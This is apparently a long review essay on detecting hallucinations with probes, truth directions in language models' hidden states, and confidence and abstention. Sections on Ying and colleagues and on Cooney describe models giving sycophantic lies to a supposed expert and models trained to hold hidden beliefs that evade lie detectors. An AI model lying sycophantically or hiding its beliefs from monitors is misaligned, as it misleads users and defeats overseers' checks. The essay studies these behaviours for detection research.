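Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before their final answer, and often reach several intermediate answers on the way. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether these intermediate answers were correct. The probes were accurate and well calibrated, and could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the reasoning when the probe indicated a correct answer cut the number of tokens by 24% without reducing performance. Without this intervention, the models kept reasoning after reaching the right answer, so they were not making full use of the information in their internal states.

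In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in these studies, for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each of these items as supported or not. A linear probe distinguished supported from unsupported items with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, it correctly flagged 65% of the unsupported ones.

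The labels were noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process missed about a fifth of them. The probe's advantage depends on the task and the model. On short trivia questions, the probe scored 0.95 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.84 for the best output measure. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.94, slightly higher than the linear probe's 0.92.

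The most informative result is that probes can also find errors in text that the model did not write. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models, this time adjusting some of each model's parameters along with the probe, and used each probe to find errors in the other models' answers. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. The probes therefore can't depend mainly on a trace that hallucinating leaves in the model. They seem to detect how any model with some information about the subject represents a claim. Probes on larger models consistently did better, and errors by larger models were harder to find, perhaps because smaller models lacked the information needed to detect them.

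Obeso and colleagues say their method is least suited to errors of relation, in which every name and place is real but the connection between them is wrong. These are also the errors for which step 3 is most likely to be true.

### Obama and Chicago

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because he lived and worked there and his name often appears with the city's. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a wrong answer based on this kind of association comes from the same internal process as a correct one.

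They start from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, which traced how models recall facts in three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model builds up the hidden state at the subject's name. The state at "Obama" comes to include information such as his office, his family and the cities connected with him.
2. In the middle layers, attention copies this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer.
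3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for, which should be Honolulu.

If the connection with Chicago is stronger than the one with Honolulu, the third step may extract Chicago. The model has still recognised the subject, moved the information and retrieved a city that really is connected with him. It would use much the same process to complete "Barack Obama worked as a community organiser in the city of", where "Chicago" is correct. (Cheang and colleagues' own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

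With the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", by contrast, the model may have stored nothing about anyone of that name. The first step then produces little information, and the second has little to copy. The model may answer "Portland" just because Portland is a common kind of answer to such a question.

To distinguish these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

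JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If blocking attention from "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%, the divergence is 0.28, treating all other tokens as one alternative. If blocking attention from "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 6% to 5%, the divergence is only about 0.0002.

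A false answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, which means it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A false answer below that average counts as an unassociated hallucination.

The questions did not actually include birthplaces. They asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, using facts from Wikidata. Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 of them to each of two models, with these results:

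| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

For LLaMA, associated hallucinations were 11% of all answers and 16% of the errors.

### Recall is easier to detect than truth

Inside LLaMA, associated hallucinations looked much like correct answers. The hidden states at the subject's name were about as large in both cases, whereas those for unassociated hallucinations were up to 5% smaller in the middle layers. By layer 25, the last-token states of different correct answers had become quite dissimilar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means two states point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated). The average was also about 0.2 among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated ones. The states for unassociated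 hallucinations still mostly reflected the shared wording of the prompt because they held little information about the particular person.

The researchers then tested five detectors on each kind of error separately. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
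|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five worked well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the answer's probability was no better than guessing, so LLaMA was typically as confident in these errors as in its correct answers. Agreement among repeated answers, which did so well in Liu and colleagues' comparison, reached only 0.62 here.

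The last-token probe's score of 0.69 is poor but above chance (0.5). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.72, so the hidden states do contain some information that distinguishes associated errors from correct answers. That information might not be about correctness itself. If the model is worse at questions about mothers than about fathers, for example, a probe could score above chance by recognising which relation the question asks about. The 0.69 is probably not the upper limit, because this probe read only the final layer and better methods can get more information from the same model. In Liu and colleagues' study, a detector that read hidden states across the whole text scored 0.834, compared with 0.795 for the early probes.

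Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to refuse when they would otherwise hallucinate. They replaced 1,000 hallucinations with refusals, left 1,000 correct answers unchanged, and tested LLaMA on new questions. After training on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of the questions that would have produced one, but after training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of the questions that would have produced those. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the questions where it would have made an associated error and 29.5% of those it would have answered correctly, so its refusals did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

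LLaMA produced associated hallucinations more often when the subject was popular. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated hallucinations and 5% were correct. In the most popular group, the shares were 34%, 14% and 52%. The researchers warn that associated hallucinations may be a substantial part of what users encounter, since people often ask about well-known subjects. This seems right, though even in the most popular group these hallucinations made up only 29% of errors.

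*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a detector that is consistent with this account and requires no labelled answers. It measures the statistical dependence between the hidden states of the question and those of the answer, and flags the answer if the dependence is weak. On average, its AUROC was 29% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best other method that needs only one answer and no training. It would probably catch "Portland" but miss "Chicago", because "Chicago" depends strongly on the question.

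### Is the result circular?

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention from the subject, then reported that associated hallucinations and correct answers both depend heavily on it. They acknowledge that this part of the result follows from the sorting. They respond that they also altered the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token, which they had not used to sort the answers. These changes had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much smaller effects on unassociated hallucinations.

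This is only a partial answer, because information about the subject reaches the last token mainly through attention, so an error that is sensitive to blocking that attention will usually be sensitive to changes on either side of it. The popularity result is more independent because page views come from outside the model. Page views still distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, but failed completely on associated ones. The sorting also didn't guarantee that a probe trained to distinguish associated errors from correct answers would perform so poorly.

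The more serious limitation is that both models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the questions cover only four relations. Obeso and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model but did not separate associated errors from the rest. Their score of 0.95 on trivia might mean that larger models can distinguish associated errors better, or that few of the errors were of that kind.

### Transfer to other languages and subjects

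If models had a single internal sign of error, a detector trained in one language should work in another. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested this on six models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic. Their detector combined token probabilities with measures of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer.

Training and testing in English gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, depending on the model. Training in English and testing in Arabic gave 0.43 to 0.78. Phi-4-mini did as well on Arabic after training in English as after training in Arabic, while SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, did worse than guessing. With training in Arabic and testing in English, no model exceeded 0.66. Aya's score on English fell from 0.83 with English training to 0.57 with Arabic training.

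Changing the subject matter also had mixed effects. Detectors trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA scored between 0.55 and 0.86 on HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions. Detectors trained on HalluScore scored between 0.44 and 0.74 on the Arabic TruthfulQA. Each test set had only about 200 questions, so small differences between these scores are unreliable. Alansari and colleagues suggest that transfer works better in models with more balanced multilingual training, but comparing six models that differ in many other ways can't establish this.

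Right and wrong answers can differ inside the model even when a detector fails to transfer between languages. SILMA's detector scored 0.70 when it stayed in English and 0.79 when it stayed in Arabic, so there was a difference to detect in each language, but not the same one. This would be expected if the detectors learn signs of specific problems, such as an unfamiliar name or an unstable guess, rather than a general sign of falsehood.

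### Which errors step 3 describes

Step 3 is not true of all errors. It fails most clearly for guesses about unfamiliar subjects, such as Brenda Johnston's birthplace. In Cheang and colleagues' data for LLaMA, 84% of errors were unassociated, and a simple probe distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93. The output probabilities were also more spread out for these errors.

Step 3 also fails for at least some errors on questions the model could have answered correctly. The looped models' hidden states differed between successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same question, and the reasoning models' states differed between right and wrong intermediate answers. As with the calculator with the worn contact, someone who measures the right place can detect the error.

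Step 3 is much closer to the truth for associated errors, at least in small models. The internal states differ weakly, but the tested detectors could not use the difference reliably. A model that wrongly answers "Chicago" with high confidence may be in nearly the same state as when it recalls a fact, and asking it again will often produce the same answer.

The evidence is weakest for falsehoods that the model has learned as facts. On TruthfulQA, where many questions invite common misconceptions, the detectors in *CrossHallu* still reached 0.67 to 0.83 in English. But they might do this by recognising topics on which a model tends to be wrong. A cleaner test would compare, within one large model, myths and true statements that appeared equally often in its training text. If a probe could tell them apart, even on topics it wasn't trained on, it would be responding to something closer to truth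 than to familiarity. Researchers who look for truth directions in hidden states are trying to find such a signal.

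## Do models represent truth, or only things that go along with it?

A probe that catches a model's wrong answers may only be detecting that the model is guessing. To study truth more directly, researchers give the model ready-made statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and look for a truth direction, a direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. If a model has one, its hidden states contain information about whether a claim is true as well as about whether the model recognises the claim's subject.

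### A truth direction in two dimensions

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the idea with an imaginary model whose hidden states contain only two numbers, so each statement can be plotted as a point on a graph. One number, "match", is positive if the sentence names a city and the country it is in, and the other, "truth", is positive if the sentence is true.

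| Statement | Match | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +2 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −2 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | +2 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | −2 | +2 |

A probe trained only on sentences without "not" could use match, truth or the sum of the two, because each separates the training examples perfectly. On sentences with "not", a probe that uses truth is still right, but one that uses match is always wrong, and one that uses the sum gives every sentence a score of zero, which is no better than guessing. High accuracy on sentences like those in training therefore doesn't show that a probe uses truth.

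### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They wrote out each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded the hidden state for each version. They also subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, with the penalty

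(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the right-hand term, the probe could avoid any penalty by giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 get a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. A series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model's answers, so the drop may have come from the extra text rather than from the wrong answers in it. The test therefore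 may not show that the model represented the right answer while giving a wrong one.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt the method for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, using plain factual statements and their negations. Accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest score the method allows. Most of the probes had learned to detect the word "not". At one layer, the average probability of being true was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for statements with one. These probabilities add up to 1 and are close to 0 and 1, so the penalty is almost zero whichever statements are true.

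Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of this kind of consistency could single out truth. For any property a statement might have, such as being "true and commonly believed", the probability that the statement has the property and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1.

Training with labels didn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, and it classified 83% of scientific statements correctly using the last layer. On negated versions of such statements, its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. They then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements reached only 53% to 60%, depending on the layer. The probe had apparently learned something like match.

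Marks and Tegmark (2023) also used labels, with simpler statements about cities and other unambiguous facts. They found directions that separated true statements from false ones across topics and sentence structures. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the direction sometimes differed even between closely related statements, such as those saying a city is in a country and those saying it is not. One explanation Marks and Tegmark considered was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without a single truth feature.

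### Four conditions for representing truth

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal signal should meet before anyone treats it as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The signal is mostly right about things the model should know from its training.
- **Coherence.** It treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives the same verdict when the wording changes, and extends to combinations such as "A and B".
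- **Uniformity.** One way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the signal, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

A signal can meet each of these to varying degrees. The last is necessary because a probe can extract accurate predictions that aren't the model's own. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can predict prices very well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes these predictions nor acts on them.

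The probes meet the accuracy condition easily on simple facts. Whether they meet the other three is the subject of two studies from 2026.

### Negation, layers and instructions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of that kind from layer 4 onward. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, which means they rated nearly every false statement as more likely to be true than nearly every true one. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way also worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and".

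They also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not", like match in the sketch, and how much lay along a direction that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 38% and 10%. They were about equal at layer 12, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. The model seems to represent early on that Paris goes with France, and only in later layers whether the sentence is true.

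This supports coherence, at least for simple sentences in the second half of a recent model's layers. But it doesn't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of LLaMA 30B, where the problem should have disappeared. Their model was older, their statements were more varied, and their probes were small neural networks rather than linear ones. Any of these differences might be responsible.

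The truth direction also depends on the prompt's instructions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found for the statement alone, but several differently worded questions gave directions close to one another. Questions also helped some probes generalise. A probe trained on sums with two operations classified the simple city statements poorly when the model just read them, but its average AUROC rose to 0.96 when the prompt asked whether they were correct.

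Burns and colleagues anticipated something like this, noting that their method requires a model that can evaluate a statement and is actually doing so. If a model fully evaluates claims only when the prompt calls for it, a truth signal might be missing while the model writes a biography, even though it would appear if someone asked about each sentence.

### Do truth directions hold across subjects?

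Poulis and colleagues tested whether difficulty matters by making harder statements from the same facts about cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on statements like this had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with only 0.57 for a probe trained on similar statements about two cities.

Results for arithmetic were similar. A probe trained on calculations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, with no question in the prompt. But it did much worse on calculations with two operations. On calculations with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", even a probe trained on them reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether they were correct. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are less universal than earlier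 papers claimed.

They did not check whether the models could solve these problems. The wrong sums were off by at most 10, so judging them required working out the exact answer. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't do a three-step calculation without writing out the steps, it doesn't represent whether the answer is correct, and a probe can't detect it. In that case, the low scores reflect the limits of the model's arithmetic and are weak evidence against a common truth direction.

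Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead. Their paper came out two months before the one by Poulis and colleagues, but its main argument applies to both. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
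| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four but failed on two datasets about lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the user's expectation.

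Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one dataset. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that a general truth direction may exist even when probes fail to transfer, because training on one subject may not find it. They propose that general and narrow directions coexist, and tested this by removing the general directions from the hidden states and training new probes on what was left. The new probes still worked on the subject they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others.

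The argument about transfer is correct, so the failures Poulis and colleagues found can't rule out a general direction either. But the success of the combined probe is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one number in a two-number model marks truth for cities and is zero for sums, while the other marks truth for sums and is zero for cities. A probe trained only on cities would fail completely on sums, but a probe trained on both could add the two numbers and be right every time, even though the model has no common signal for truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be mixtures of this kind.

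The combined probe has to classify a true statement as honest in the ordinary datasets but as a lie in the dataset about pretending. A direction that tracked only truth could not do both, so the probe must also use something about the context.

A more informative test is whether a probe trained on many subjects works on a new one. Junteng Liu and co-authors (2024) trained probes on more than 40 varied datasets and found that the probes transferred well to other tasks. Ying and colleagues cite this result but warn that new types of deception may escape even a broadly trained probe. Cooney's *Did you lie?* (2026) supports this warning. Cooney tested lie detectors on 31 open models that had been told to lie, and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors that read hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to have a hidden belief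 that contradicts what they say. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Truth directions therefore only partly satisfy uniformity. They carry over well between simple statements on different subjects, but not reliably to statements that need several steps of reasoning or to situations that encourage the model to say something other than the truth.

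### Does the model use the signal?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a truth signal by changing the signal and watching the output. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true or false, and altered its hidden states along the truth direction while it processed the question. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if the model then systematically gives worse verdicts, it was probably using that direction. But a model might use the signal when asked whether a statement is true without using it when it writes ordinary answers.

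Ying and colleagues took 1,024 ordinary factual questions and compared the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct answer with the probability it gave to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then pushed the model along various truth directions. The narrow directions raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

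These effects are small. The narrow directions also did almost nothing on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, and had the most effect where it was already confidently right. This is discouraging for self-correction, which requires changing wrong answers. So the evidence that the model uses the narrow directions is weak, and the evidence on the general direction suggests that the model does not use it. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be suitable for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

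### Are models indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a truth signal at all. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that language models are indifferent to truth. They draw on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the liar, who cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, and the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Mácha applies this distinction to hallucination in *Language Without Propositions*. He writes that a model that hallucinates is "not mistaken about the world, but altogether indifferent to it", because it produces whatever continues the text plausibly. He thinks the model's position is even worse than that of the bullshitter, who understands what truth is and could choose to respect it.

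Murray Shanahan, whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, says that a bare language model has no notion of truth because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". He accepts that it contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for having true beliefs as such, but people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict, as in the artificial experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that, because models are trained to predict the next word, they don't represent the world.

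This reply refutes the claim that a predictor *cannot* represent truth, but not the claim that models are indifferent to it, because a bullshitter may know what is true. Refuting the second claim would require showing that the signal controls what models say, and the evidence for that is weakest. The sycophancy experiment supports the sceptics. The model gave one answer when asked alone and a different answer when a supposed expert preferred it, so whatever information it had about the right answer did not determine what it said.

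Post-training may have made this worse. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training separates sycophancy from other kinds of untruth inside the model, which could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. If they are right, indifference results partly from how developers train assistants and may not be inherent to prediction.

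### Do models have anything that could be true or false?

Mácha mainly argues that models lack propositions, because they don't store each claim in a separate place and correcting one can damage others. He also thinks this explains their weak reasoning. To conclude that the path will be wet from "if it rains, the path will be wet" and "it is raining", a model has to represent "it is raining" as true.

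But he also concedes that models do represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. They lack a dedicated vector for each proposition, which he recommends adding. So the disagreement is largely about whether a representation has to be separate from others to be true or false.

A system doesn't seem to need to store each fact separately to have states that are accurate or inaccurate. A straight line fitted to the sizes and prices of 500 houses has no separate place for the price of any one house. If someone corrects one price and fits the line again, the estimates for the other houses will shift, but each estimate is still right or wrong. Mixing facts together is a problem, though, because it makes them difficult to correct individually.

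The probing results may support Mácha's argument more than his own examples do. A truth direction that turns almost 90 degrees when someone adds a question doesn't look like a fixed list of claims, each marked true or false, but people don't have such a list either. Hardly anyone has a stored opinion about whether exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany, and most people would work it out when asked.

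Mácha also argues from Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we assume that most of them are true. Mácha thinks models hallucinate too much for us to assume this. Herrmann and Levinstein, who also draw on Davidson, assume mostly true beliefs only on suitable questions. If we were trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language, we would start with their beliefs about whether it is raining, and wouldn't expect them to have true beliefs about quantum computing. By this standard, a model's errors about obscure people matter less than its reliability about capital cities.

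### Truth and what informed people would say

Even a signal that met all four conditions might not track truth. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth people already agree on. In such a dataset, the true statements are also the ones informed people accept, so the probe could be detecting either property. Levinstein and Herrmann list several other properties it might detect, including "true and easily verified online" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". They doubt that anyone could rule out all of them and still label the statements correctly.

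The statements used by Ying and colleagues offer a clue. Frodo never existed, so he never carried anything to Mordor, but a knowledgeable person would say that he did. "I told the jury the correct information" is in the dataset because it describes good behaviour, and nobody in particular is making the claim. Yet probes transfer well between these statements and facts about boiling water. What the statements have in common looks more like approval by a sensible, informed person than agreement with the world. (Another possibility is that the probes detect some difference in style, since a language model wrote most of the statements.)

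To separate the two, researchers would need cases where informed people were wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, although bacteria cause many of them. Suppose researchers trained a model only on text written before then and gave it the statement "Bacteria cause many stomach ulcers." A signal for informed opinion would mark the statement as false, while a signal for truth could mark it as true only if the model had worked this out from the evidence in the text. None of the experiments above includes a case like this. In a companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns hoped that similar methods might eventually recover superhuman beliefs from a model. That would require a signal that differs from informed opinion when informed opinion is wrong.

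The distinction between truth and informed opinion matters less for catching hallucinations. An invented dissertation title and the claim that Obama was born in Chicago are both false, and informed people would reject both. A model with a reliable signal for what informed people would say could in principle use it to catch these errors, but it would miss any error that informed people share.

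## Does a model hold a measure of its own confidence, and does it act on it?

A model can avoid many of its hallucinations without representing truth. The model in the birthday example had no information about the 200 missing people, but its probabilities showed when it was guessing, so it needed only a rule for declining to answer. A real model might lack a measure of confidence, the rule or both. Researchers measure confidence in three main ways, which often give different results.

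### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives its answer. If the answer has several tokens, researchers can multiply their probabilities. This method takes only one run, but the result is sensitive to wording. A model that is sure about the capital of France might split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so that neither has a high probability.

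Agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem if one compares meanings rather than words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a minor painter was born. Seven answers give Lyon, in various wordings, two give Marseille and one gives Nice, so the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same and 2.3 if they all meant different things. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded sentences about Lyon would also score 2.3, even though the model never changed its answer.

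Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply is generated text like any other, so it depends on how post-training taught the model to talk about itself. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) cites 2024 research which found that deployed models rarely express uncertainty, even when they are wrong, and that they give overconfident replies when asked for their confidence. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment with 404 participants, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less inclined to agree with the system and improved their accuracy. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

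These measures can miss different errors. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) divides errors into four types, based on whether the model repeats the answer across samples and whether its token probabilities are high, to predict which kind of detector would catch each type. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability, neither agreement nor token probability will reveal the error.

### What has changed since 2022

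Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had a model answer a question, asked the same model whether its answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. In addition, they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before proposing an answer. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated on them.

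The calibration results mainly concern models that have only been pretrained, but most people now use post-trained assistants, whose raw probabilities can be far too high. For GPT-4o, a later team had to raise the softmax temperature to 4.1 before its probabilities matched its accuracy. When only two answers are plausible, that temperature turns a raw probability of 99% into 75%. The correction doesn't change which answers rank highest, so overconfident probabilities may still separate right answers from wrong ones.

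The research question has also changed. Kadavath and colleagues mainly asked whether confidence predicts correctness. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, the team that recalibrated GPT-4o, asked whether a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

### When models choose not to answer

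Kumaran and colleagues took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and gave each one four options, with a language model writing the three wrong ones. One question asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options included a plausible name, Kazuo Tanaka, and an absurd one, "Golden Gate". The main analysis covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

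1. The models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option. In a separate run, they showed each model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The models got the same questions with a fifth option, for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and told the models to be careful, though every question did have one.
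3. The researchers altered Gemma's hidden states to raise or lower its confidence, and measured how often it abstained.
4. The models had to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold in the prompt.

The option to abstain can't have influenced the confidence measured in the first phase. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in that phase. In the second phase, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%.

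The researchers modelled abstention as a soft threshold on first-phase confidence. With C for GPT-4o's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ for the function that turns any number into a probability, the simplest version is

p(abstain) = σ(2.746 − 4.871 C)

These coefficients give GPT-4o a 78% chance of abstaining at 30% confidence and a 16% chance at 90% confidence. They put its implicit threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to abstain or answer, at 56%. The paper's own estimate is 77%, from a statistical model that also includes the difficulty of the question.

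Abstention might have depended on something other than confidence, so the researchers also tested the effects of a question's difficulty, how closely it matched text on Wikipedia, and its subject matter and structure. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 runs with the options in different orders. When they included confidence and these factors together in one statistical model, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other factor.

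However, GPT-4o's choice of which questions to answer depended only loosely on its confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to just 69.1%. If its answers would otherwise have stayed the same, it would have been right on about 340 of the 566 questions it declined. On a separate set of questions, its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence ranked the answers equally well here, answering only the 434 questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of at least 81%.

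Gemma's abstentions seem to have helped even less. It abstained on 27.2% of the questions, was right on 41.6% and was wrong on 31.2%. This makes it right on 57.1% of the questions it answered, compared with 55.1% in the first phase. (The paper reports 60.5%, which assumes that Gemma answered 68.8% of the questions, but abstaining on 27.2% means that it answered 72.8%.)

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. This was reasonable, since about 40 abstentions would have been hard to analyse, but it means the results describe only models that readily abstain when a prompt invites them to.

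### Raising and lowering confidence

The results so far are correlations. To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's hidden state while it runs. They could do this only with Gemma because it was the only model whose internals they could access.

They built the vector from Gemma's hidden states at the last token of second-phase prompts. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that accuracy would be the same in both groups. For each question they computed a margin, the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. They then chose 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, averaged the hidden states in each group, and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one:

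v = average(high margin) − average(low margin)

Adding the vector v should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. The researchers scaled v to 3% of the usual size of the hidden state, multiplied it by up to 2, and applied it at one layer at a time on 500 new questions.

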